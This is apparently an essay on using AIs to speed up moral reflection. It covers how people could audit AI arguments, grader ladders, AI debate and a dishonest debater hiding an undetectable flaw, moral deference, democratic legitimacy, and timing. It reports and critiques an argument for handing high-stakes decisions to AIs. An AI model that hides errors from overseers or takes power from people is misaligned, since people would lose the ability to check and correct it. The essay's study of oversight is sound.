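The new criteria are probably fairer but much easier to satisfy. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either the two are almost equally good at moral reasoning or the test can no longer distinguish between them. Another concern is that AIs rewrote the criteria used to test AIs. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of test can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis, or whether the model reaches its judgements for the right reasons.

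Testers can find many errors in a model's moral judgements without knowing the right answers. If a model condemns an act in one version of a story and approves of it in another, and the versions differ only in morally irrelevant details, at least one verdict is wrong. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, which found that adding emotional details with no moral relevance could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This kind of test can't detect an error that the model makes in every version.

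### Reading the whole argument

People could also check a fast reflection by reading it, but this is difficult even if the AIs are extremely reliable, because small error rates add up over many steps, as in the earlier 100-step example. If the AIs make a mistake at only one step in 1,000, an argument of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake. At 10,000 steps, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

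Reviewers who catch nine mistakes out of ten would raise the first figure to about 90%. But if no reviewer can recognise three in ten of the mistakes, the figure can't rise above 74%, however many reviewers there are. A moral view that rests on several separate arguments is safer, because it can still hold if one of them fails. For example, someone may oppose factory farming both because of the suffering and because she thinks animals have rights. Conclusions about a galaxy full of digital minds are less likely to have several separate arguments behind them.

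The other difficulty is the amount of reading. In the earlier example, a million AIs did 2 × 10^10 hours of thinking in 83 days. If a person can audit 100 hours of that reasoning in one hour, the audit takes 2 × 10^8 hours, or 100,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Ten thousand auditors would need ten years, about 44 times as long as the AIs took, and it isn't clear where that many qualified people would come from.

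Auditors could save time by checking a random sample of steps. This would tell them roughly how often the AIs go wrong, but a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular fatal mistake. Even if auditors checked 3,000 random steps and found no mistakes, they could only be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an argument of 1,000 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. To be 99% sure that such an argument had no mistakes, they would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. To support a rate that low, they would have to check around 300,000 steps and find no mistakes.

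Auditors could also read only the final argument and skip the dead ends. If the final argument took 1% of the AIs' time, 10,000 auditors could check it in about five weeks. Mathematicians check proofs this way, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it. In ethics the dead ends matter more, because the strength of a moral argument depends on how well it answers the best objections. An auditor who sees only a final argument for totalism can't tell whether the AIs found a serious objection in the second week and dropped it for a bad reason.

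Organisers could test the assumption that auditors can do their job. They could take arguments that good philosophers accept, subtly shift the meaning of a word or insert a premise that doesn't support the next step, and count how many of these errors the auditors find. If auditors missed half of them, that would be a good reason to slow down. The exercise wouldn't show how often auditors accept a false moral premise, since nobody would know which premises to plant.

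### Philosophers who grade AIs that grade AIs

Bentham's Bulldog suggests avoiding the shortage of auditors with what he calls an escalating ladder. Philosophers design tests, mark the AIs' work for the quality of its reasoning, and help developers improve the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then mark the next generation's work, and so on, so human philosophers do this work only for the first generation.

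The ladder depends on graders being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. People often can. A graduate student can see that Parfit is exceptionally good without being able to write like him. But checking isn't always easier than finding. Anyone with a calculator can check that two large numbers multiply to a third, even if finding those two numbers took a computer a year. Checking that a chess move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because the checker has to consider every reply. If Dai is right that philosophical debate has no fixed number of rounds, checking a moral argument may be more like checking the chess move.

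Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to reward competence whether or not they agree with the conclusion. He admits this might produce a superb Kantian and a superb utilitarian with equally good marks. He thinks that at some level of competence a philosopher would see the truth of the right theory, as a competent biologist sees the truth of evolution. The experts who wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions hadn't reached that level, or at least their marks didn't show that they had.

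Graders also find it hard to ignore conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog allows them to treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. In 1730, many respectable philosophers might have concluded that an AI was reasoning badly if it demanded the immediate release of every slave. Forethought's list of topics for its conversation with him includes the danger of locking in something mediocre by selecting against conclusions humans find weird. A reader of his essay predicted that a superintelligence will tell us that moral realism is false, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog will still refuse to accept it.

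A bias on one rung can also pass to the next. If the first graders slightly overrate confident writing, the AIs they approve will tend to write confidently and may reward confidence in their successors. Researchers could look for this in subjects with known answers by having weak graders mark the work of stronger AIs over several rungs and checking when the marks become inaccurate. If that happened after three rungs in mathematics, using ten in ethics would be reckless, though marks that stayed accurate for ten rungs would be mildly encouraging.

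### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written extensively on advanced AI, has proposed using the subjects with answers more directly. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan and considers it arguably the most promising one:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or basic policies for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases and another general principles. They might also differ in how far they will sacrifice simplicity to fit the data.
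2. The AIs answer questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can find out who was right.
3. People put moral questions to whichever AIs did best.

This should remove a lot of bad reasoning. Overconfidence, ignoring inconvenient evidence and losing track of large numbers all make an AI's forecasts worse, and they are also bad habits in ethics. For example, people struggle to feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion. An AI that had learned to take scale seriously in other subjects might avoid that mistake.

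The plan works less well when the AIs disagree about something that only ethics can settle. Suppose one AI favours simple theories, another gives more weight to judgements about cases, and the first does better in physics. When asked about population ethics, the first AI recommends totalism because it is simple. But its success in physics may only show that the laws of physics are simple, and much of the disagreement between totalists and their critics is about whether the moral truth is simple too.

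Two AIs might also do equally well on every question whose answer can be checked and differ only in their moral starting points, so a forecasting tournament couldn't distinguish them. For example, one might think that torturing an innocent person is never justified, and the other that it would be justified if it prevented enough headaches. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that getting ethics right may require the right initial intuitions, and he suggests combining the views of several of the best AIs so that the peculiarities of one don't decide everything. This is a sensible precaution, but someone still has to decide how much weight each AI's views get.

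### When separate systems agree

If different teams built AIs by different methods and the AIs reached the same moral view, that would seem to be evidence for the view. Bentham's Bulldog would use this agreement as a further check on the ladder, and would trust the AIs most on questions where several of these plans give the same answer.

How strongly agreement among AIs supports a conclusion depends on how likely they would be to agree if it were false. Suppose a conclusion starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the AIs would agree on it 90% of the time if it were. If shared training would lead them to agree on it 60% of the time even if it were false, their agreement raises the probability only to 60%. If they were independent enough that this figure was just 5%, their agreement would raise it to about 95%. Today's models share many of their errors on questions with known answers, so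 they are probably closer to the first case.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a more modest use of agreement. People would build many models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with each other and with human reasoning left out of their training data, and keep improving them. The models could give different answers, as long as each rated the others' plans as acceptable and not disastrous. This standard is much easier to meet than convergence, and it suits anyone who mainly wants to prevent terrible mistakes.

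Dai replied that such tests could easily miss errors nobody had thought to look for, since there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that the models would fail on and people haven't yet noticed. A tester in 1750 could have questioned the models about promises, property and punishment, but wouldn't have thought to ask whether it is wrong to delete a conscious computer program. Dai would rather understand philosophy as well as we understand mathematics, or gather very good thinkers in a safe place with no deadline. Both seem safer than comparing models, but they could take so long that most of the time saved by fast reflection would be lost.

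### Debate before a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way for people to check reasoning beyond their own ability. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. If one AI says that step 412 of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the two argue about that step, then about the disputed part of it, until the question is small enough for the judge to decide without reading the whole argument. The researchers hoped that the AIs would find it harder to defend a false claim than to expose one.

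In experiments where the right answer is known, debate often helps judges find it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, models argued about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). These judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might have been assigned the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, judges who heard a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question on their own.

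Moral questions resemble the cases without a hidden text. Khan's debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, but no text records whether a barely happy life adds value. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) by Salman Rahman and colleagues comes a little closer to moral questions, because its human judges had strong prior opinions about COVID-19. They judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. This suggests that debate may help even prejudiced judges, but evidence could still settle those claims.

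A moral debate about totalism would often narrow to a question like whether it is worse to create a person in misery than to create a thousand people whose lives are barely good. The judge can understand this question perfectly well and still have only her intuition to go on, and another fair-minded judge might decide the other way. The debate would be useful for identifying exactly where they disagree, but it wouldn't establish who is right.

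The debaters may also be better at arguing for some theories than others. *MoReBench* asked models to reason within five moral theories. The models scored about 65% on average for Kantian ethics and for utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. An AI defending virtue ethics might lose to one defending utilitarianism because it argues less well, even if virtue ethics is the better theory. Having each AI argue both sides in turn wouldn't remove this disadvantage, since whichever copy defended virtue ethics would have the same weakness.

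Long arguments create a further problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to tell the judge which step is wrong. If the mistake could be in any of 1,000 steps, each looks 99.9% likely to be fine. A judge who accepts such arguments because nobody can identify a faulty step will sometimes accept a falsehood. If the judge instead rejects every long argument that an opponent distrusts but can't refute, she will also reject sound ones, including any that took fast reflection to discover.

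## Whether people may adopt moral conclusions they did not reach

A judge who can't settle a moral debate may still have good evidence that the AIs reason better than she does. Suppose they have passed every test anyone could devise and report that the critical-level view of population ethics is correct. A voter might believe the report without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. A government might go further and forbid anyone to create a billion barely happy minds. If the voter is wrong to trust the AIs, she has a false belief, but the government would be forcing the conclusion on people who reject it. So someone could think the voter may take the AIs' word but the government may not.

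### Taking an adviser's word

If a stranger tells you that the museum closes at five, you can simply believe her. It seems odder to ask her whether eating meat is wrong, accept her answer without hearing any reasons, and change your diet. Philosophers call this moral deference.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) explains the oddity by separating knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. A person who understands can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. For example, someone who understands why it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken can judge whether the same reasons apply to eggs, while someone who has only been told that it is wrong has to ask again. Hills also thinks that acting well requires responding to the reasons that make an act right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to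 has done the right thing, but he deserves less moral credit for it.

Hills accepts that some people should defer. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When the women around him say someone is sexist, he should probably believe them, even if he can't see why. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that relying on a trustworthy witness may be less than ideal without being bad, since ignoring the witness wouldn't give anyone more understanding.

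In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that our unease about moral deference is a problem for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a chemist. If it still seems strange, we have some reason to doubt that ethics is like chemistry. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation friendlier to deference. We are suspicious of deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than we are, and in ethics nearly everyone we meet is in that position.

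This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the oddity remains even when an adviser is known to be much more reliable. A man who stopped visiting his mother because a highly reliable AI said the visits were wrong, though he saw nothing wrong with them, would still seem to be missing something.

David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference* on the grounds that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. A hospital administrator deciding which of two patients gets the last bed might choose correctly 80% of the time, while an AI adviser would do so 95% of the time. If she relies on her own judgement, she will wrong four times as many patients as she would by deferring. Enoch thinks that deference in cases like this can be admirable and even required. He thinks it still makes us uneasy because of what it may reveal about the administrator's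 emotions. We want her to care about the patient's pain, but someone who acts on an expert's verdict may care only about avoiding whatever the expert calls wrong.

The administrator doesn't have to ignore her own opinion, though. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a person should weigh an AI authority's verdict together with her own reasons, rather than let it replace them. If the administrator and the AI make independent errors, the AI is right in about 83% of their disagreements. She should follow it, but with less confidence than its 95% record suggests. A colleague who was right 97% of the time should usually overrule the AI, because it would be right in only 37% of their disagreements.

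Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to about deferring to a reliable adviser. Hills is mostly concerned with how deference affects the person who defers, and Enoch with how refusing to defer affects everyone else. If a decision affects a billion minds, quadrupling the risk of wronging them to act with fuller understanding would be self-indulgent. Understanding matters more when a woman is deciding whether to forgive her brother, because forgiving him on an adviser's instructions may hardly be forgiveness.

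### Skills that go unused

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that habitually deferring to machines could lead to what she called moral deskilling. People become good at noticing what matters in a situation through practice, and the skill may decay if machines take over the practice. Deferring once probably does little harm to anyone's judgement.

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) apply the warning to AI advisers and compare them with satellite navigation, which seems to weaken people's sense of direction. Someone who can no longer read maps can make up for it by getting better at using the device. Vallor thinks no such gain could make up for losing the ability to judge right and wrong, because that ability is part of a good character.

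Nobody has shown moral deskilling in an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, researchers reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before they began using an AI system, and in 22% of those they later did without it. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use the AI at random, so something else may explain the drop. A similar decline in moral judgement would be much harder to notice, because there is no laboratory test for what people overlooked.

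Deskilling would cause practical problems for a fast reflection even if moral skill had no value of its own. The public would need that skill to audit the AIs' arguments, vote on them, and notice if the AIs' advice got worse.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai would reduce the risk by designing advisers that inspire people instead of acting as authorities. A man who wants his friend to know that it is raining can point to the window instead of telling her, and then her belief doesn't depend on his honesty. A moral adviser could likewise ask questions and suggest cases until the user sees the point. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that even testimony can produce understanding if speaker and listener work on the question together. In another proposal, users supply their own moral principles and the AI helps them apply these. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that such an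 adviser could become an echo chamber, and would help people with terrible principles just as well.

These designs work only if people pay attention to the reasons, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) had 1,269 people read advice for or against pushing a stranger in front of a trolley to save five others, then asked them whether it is right to do so.

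| Source and form of advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice mattered a great deal, but neither the argument nor the named source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and find a justification afterwards. The experiment took place in 2023 and used answers that ChatGPT had written in 2022. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, a question on which few people have a settled view.

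*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas between self-interest and altruism. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but found them no more persuasive. In another study, participants talked to a real language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or useless answers at first. The quality of those answers had no effect on how persuasive its later moral advice was. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

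The researchers conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough. That is a reasonable reading, although a recommendation given without reasons may also prompt people to think of good reasons themselves. Either way, if an AI explained its conclusions to the public and people agreed, that wouldn't show that the explanation had persuaded them.

### Being right and being in charge

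Even if each person may believe an AI's moral conclusions, it doesn't follow that those conclusions may become law. Some philosophers judge a way of making decisions purely by its results. Richard Arneson, for example, holds that a form of government is legitimate if, over time, it produces better consequences than any feasible alternative. If AIs' decisions had better results than those of parliaments, this view would favour letting AIs decide, even if nobody understood how they reached their decisions.

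David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Your doctor may know much better than you do what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control your diet. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, where "qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so nobody can meet this standard by claiming to be wiser.

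Estlund still cares about results. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because everyone can accept the procedure and partly because the procedure does better than chance. His argument might therefore allow an AI some authority if its moral superiority were as hard to dispute as a chess program's superiority at chess. But a Catholic and a utilitarian would propose different tests of whether an AI is good at ethics, and each could reasonably reject the other's.

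In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that an acceptable procedure is not enough, and that citizens must also be able to see the laws they obey as ones they could endorse and have effective ways to contest those they can't. She objects to any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly, that is, to obey people whose decisions they cannot check or influence.

Her main example closely resembles a fast reflection. Some reformers want citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly selected people who study a question for weeks, to make binding decisions. Supporters say the rest of us can trust an assembly because its members are people like us. Lafont replies that they are like us only at the start, because the process is meant to change their opinions, and by the end they no longer think as the public does. If 70 of 100 members support a proposal, a citizen outside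 the assembly can't tell whether she would have ended up among the 70 or the 30. If she obeys anyway, she is deferring to a majority that may have rejected everything she cares about.

The objection is stronger against AIs, which weren't people like us even at the start. It is also stronger against emulations after 500 subjective years than against citizens after a few weekends of deliberation.

Lafont's critics point out that people already obey courts and central banks whose reasoning they couldn't follow. She can answer that citizens may challenge a law in court, campaign against it, or elect a government that changes it. This answer seems right, but it concedes that people don't have to understand every decision as long as they can contest it. Lafont would use assemblies to start public debates and draw attention to neglected arguments, and AIs could do that too. The debate that followed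 would take as long as people needed to persuade one another.

In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) rejects the usual objections to moral deference, including the one based on understanding, but still thinks a moderate case against deference succeeds. Landes, Francis and Everett describe her concern as the loss of what each person could contribute to the moral community. For example, someone who only takes instruction never raises the objection that would have corrected everyone else.

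### What voters did with two assemblies' advice

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge as chair, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. At the end, 87% voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, most of them only up to some stage of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

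The assembly had come very close to the public's view, but it probably hadn't changed many minds. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they hadn't changed their position in recent years. Irish people had argued about the ban since before they adopted it in 1983. The assembly may have done more to persuade politicians that a referendum was safe than to persuade voters.

In 2004, the 160 members of a citizens' assembly in British Columbia, Canada, spent most of a year studying how the province elects its legislature, a subject few people had thought about. They voted 146 to 7 to switch to a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters agreed, but the proposal failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. When the province voted on the system again in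 2009, support was only 39%.

Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed voters during the first campaign and found that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some voters knew little about the voting system but trusted the members as ordinary people who had studied it. Lafont would call this deference, but it was hardly blind, since voters chose to defer and could have refused. It was also fragile, which may be one reason support fell after memories of the assembly had faded.

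Like British Columbia, a fast reflection on population ethics would reach conclusions about a subject that most people have never discussed. If the agreement of 95% of well-informed neighbours persuaded only 58% of voters, AIs might persuade fewer. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, distinguishes convincing people to hold a deep reflection from ensuring that humanity acts on its recommendations. British Columbia achieved only the equivalent of the first. Arel hopes that advanced AI could keep people so satisfied that society would gradually accept the results. That might prevent a revolt, but people may be too comfortable to object even if they don't agree with the results.

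### Whether a handover disenfranchises people

Bentham's Bulldog wants reflective AIs to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and has several replies to the objection that this would take away people's say in their future.

He argues that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings. If nearly all future minds are digital, and their interests matter, a human monopoly on power excludes almost everyone. Giving digital minds political rights would end this exclusion and transfer power to them through ordinary voting. But a company could then make ten billion copies of one obedient mind and outvote everybody now alive. A constitution could limit the weight of copies or give humans a separate chamber with its own veto, but people would keep a large share of the power, so the handover would be less complete.

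He also suggests a compromise in which humans control the solar system and AIs control the rest of the accessible universe. This suits people who care mainly about what happens nearby, but it offers nothing to someone who thinks it would be monstrous to fill distant galaxies with barely happy minds. Humans would also depend on the AIs to keep the agreement long after humans had lost any means of enforcing it.

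Perhaps, he says, democratic participation matters only because it tends to produce good decisions. We elect representatives instead of voting on every law, we don't let children vote, and we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments scientists should develop. But these arrangements seem acceptable partly because voters can remove their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment. The legal process he proposes for taking back control would similarly let people reverse a handover, which makes it much easier to defend than a permanent one.

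If participation does matter in itself, he thinks the stakes outweigh it. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that a handover would probably benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a say. This holds only if the AIs would treat those beings better than humans would. Any would-be ruler who promised to help enough future people could make the same argument. Digital minds could also benefit without people losing their votes, since humans could vote to protect them, as they have voted to protect animals.

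Finally, he says that if disenfranchisement were a serious wrong, AIs with good moral judgement would know this and leave people free to run their own affairs. Estlund could answer that a wise king might also give his subjects a parliament, but until he did, their say in government would depend on his agreeing that they should have one.

### What each kind of approval would prove

People ratify a conclusion when they accept it as binding on them, even though others reached it. They can do this in several ways, which provide evidence of different things.

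| Form of ratification | What approval would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | Most voters agree to be bound | Whether they understood the conclusion |
| Sample of citizens taken through the argument | Roughly how many others would agree after the same explanation | Whether they followed the reasons or the guide |
| Improved versions of ourselves | What people would think after one kind of improvement | Why people as they are should obey |
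| Reversible trial | People can live with the early results | Harms that appear late |
| Standing veto | Nobody entitled to object found the plan intolerable | Whether a better plan exists |

On a view like Estlund's, a direct vote has the strongest authority, since people can reasonably accept majority rule without agreeing on ethics. But if voters respond to AI advice as Krügel's participants did, the result may mainly reflect what the AIs recommended.

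A sample of citizens could study the argument much more carefully. If 80 out of 100 randomly chosen people approved a conclusion, organisers could be fairly confident that between about 71% and 87% of the public would approve it after the same preparation, provided that the people who refused to take part weren't very different from those who did. To find out whether the reasons had persuaded them, organisers could give a second sample an equally skilful case for the opposite conclusion. If 80% of that group approved too, the first result would be worthless as evidence for the conclusion. If only 20% did, the arguments themselves would look much more important. Lafont's woman at home would still not know which side she would have taken.

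### The Sumerian priest

All of this assumes that somebody can explain the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought describes a Sumerian priest who would struggle to see why online privacy matters, and that example is a good test of the assumption.

A good teacher could make some progress with the priest. Sumerian officials sealed jars and storeroom doors with clay, and a broken seal showed that someone had opened it. The priest would understand that it is wrong to open what another man has sealed. He might then agree that strangers shouldn't read private messages, once he had some idea of what a message was.

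He would have much more trouble seeing what is wrong with a company that breaks no seals but records which pages a woman reads, combines thousands of harmless details, and works out that she is pregnant before she has told her family. He would need to know what computers can infer, who buys the results, and why a woman might be entitled to keep her pregnancy from her own household. Without that knowledge, he could repeat the teacher's conclusion but couldn't apply it to a new case, such as a shop that uses the same records to recommend books. By Hills's standard, he would know that online privacy matters without understanding why.

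Ten years in a modern city would probably be enough for him to understand, so he is intelligent enough. Much of what he lacks is familiarity with a way of life, so a better tutor could shorten the lessons only so far. People asked to ratify a conclusion about minds with unfamiliar emotions might also lack the familiarity they need, but they would have nowhere to go to gain it.

Explanation may still be enough for conclusions about what to avoid. The teacher could tell the priest that a certain use of the records would get innocent people killed, and the priest would see at once why nobody should permit it. Similarly, a conclusion from a fast reflection that we should avoid something because it would cause terrible suffering would need much less explaining than a recommendation to use the galaxies in a particular way.

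Improved versions of ourselves would have the time and ability to follow the whole argument. Their approval would matter most to people who had already decided to defer to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest why others might refuse to defer. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after years of moral reflection, you would no longer be able to justify putting your partner ahead of strangers. You might reasonably buy the present anyway. The priest could likewise learn that a version of himself raised in the twenty-first century cares deeply about online privacy, and wonder what that man has to do with him.

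### Trials and vetoes

People who can't follow an argument can sometimes judge its results. A province could ban factory farming for ten years, and its inhabitants could then decide whether to allow it again. Some would come to see the point by living with the ban, much as the priest would by living in the city.

A trial is less useful when a step can't be reversed. If people sent out a ship at 99% of the speed of light and changed their minds ten years later, a radio signal recalling it would take about 990 years to catch up. They could restrict the ship beforehand, for example by making it wait for permission before building anything at its destination. People would then approve the mission in stages, and the final approval would come from people who hadn't been born when the ship left.

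A veto requires even less understanding. Yudkowsky considered adding a "last judge" to coherent extrapolated volition, his plan for an AI to act on humanity's predicted wishes. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before the AI brought it about. She could reject the outcome but not revise it, because if she could send it back with corrections until she liked it, the future would reflect her wishes instead of humanity's.

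Her approval would show that at least one ordinary person didn't find the outcome horrifying, and that check could be enough to catch a gross error in the programming. But neither her approval nor her refusal would establish whether the outcome was good. An Athenian slaveholder shown a modern city might have vetoed it because women were voting and nobody had slaves. The judge might also approve a terrible future because its victims looked happy.

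Giving more people a veto reduces the chance that a disaster gets through, but it makes false alarms more common. If each of 100 judges has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, and any one of them can block it, they will block it 63% of the time. Requiring ten objections would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would let through a harm that only nine of the judges could recognise.

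### AI as the mediator

AI could also help people reach their own conclusions, which would leave them much less to ratify. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the top-ranked statement, and the system revises it.

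More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. The revised statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. This process comes closer to what Lafont wants than a report from superhuman philosophers does, because the members supply the opinions and can reject the result. For the same reason, it can't take them very far beyond what they already think.

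Many people may not want to take part in a deliberation that AI helps to run. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, published by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch in 2025, participants were less willing to join such a deliberation than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. People with a more favourable view of AI were less reluctant. An assembly with an AI mediator could therefore attract mostly people who already trust AI, and their approval would be poor evidence of what everyone else would accept.

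## How quickly to decide

Even if AIs finished their moral philosophy in a weekend, people would still need time to audit the arguments, debate them and vote. They could hurry those steps or spread them over decades. Which is better depends on how much is lost with each year of waiting and how much that year improves the decision.

### Three galaxies a year

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support 10^10 people, for a total of 10^23 people alive at once. If each life lasts a century, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

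Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay, even though this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years.

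The expansion of space also carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the radius of the region we could ever affect at 16.5 billion light years, and says it shrinks by about one light year annually. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies out of 20 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the same figure to argue against "a grand strategy of haste".

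Reflecting for 10,000 years would lose us about one part in 500,000 of the galaxies we could otherwise reach. Anyone who wants to do as much good as possible with the galaxies should accept that loss if the extra time improves the expected result by even a slightly larger fraction. So the size of the cosmos is hardly any reason to compress the reflection into ten years. These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, which Ord says isn't settled science.

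Bostrom accepted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want speed. Around 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might save many of them. A reflection that held back only starships would not harm these people, but if it also held back the AI that could cure them, they might die before they could be treated.

### Dying while waiting

Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year. That is nine million times the fraction of galaxies lost each year. The table compares the two and adds a column for a much safer world.

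| Length of reflection | Share of galaxies lost | Chance of catastrophe at one in six per century | Chance of catastrophe at one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.4% | 0.0002% |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| 75 years | 1 in 67 million | 13% | 0.0075% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

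Ten years of reflection at today's level of risk is more dangerous than 10,000 years in the safer world. The third column probably overstates the danger of waiting, because Ord attributes more than half of the risk to AI, and a pause in AI development would remove much of that while it lasted. Another year of reflection is worth having if it is likely to improve the outcome by more than the chance of disaster during that year. The first few years probably meet this condition easily, but the thousandth would meet it only if the world had become extremely safe.

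Lock-in is a danger as well as extinction, and the reflection itself could cause it. Ord wants humanity to secure itself first and reflect afterwards. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai answered that real security may come only near the end of the reflection, since people could drift into a mistaken outlook and never leave it, or stop early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. He would avoid giving the process a formal structure because that might make it easier to get stuck.

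Speed weakens Ord's reply, since a trap that closes slowly for the reasoners could still close within months on the calendar.

### Stopping everyone

A long halt has to bind everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that this would take a world government. Many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse, and preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war does. He also thinks people would get used to a static world, and that if ending the halt required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in that the halt was meant to avoid.

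In his reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this objection a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people can be sure the risk is low or unavoidable. This answers much of the objection, since a government could leave most of life alone. But it would still have to stop every company and country capable of taking such a step for as long as the delay lasted.

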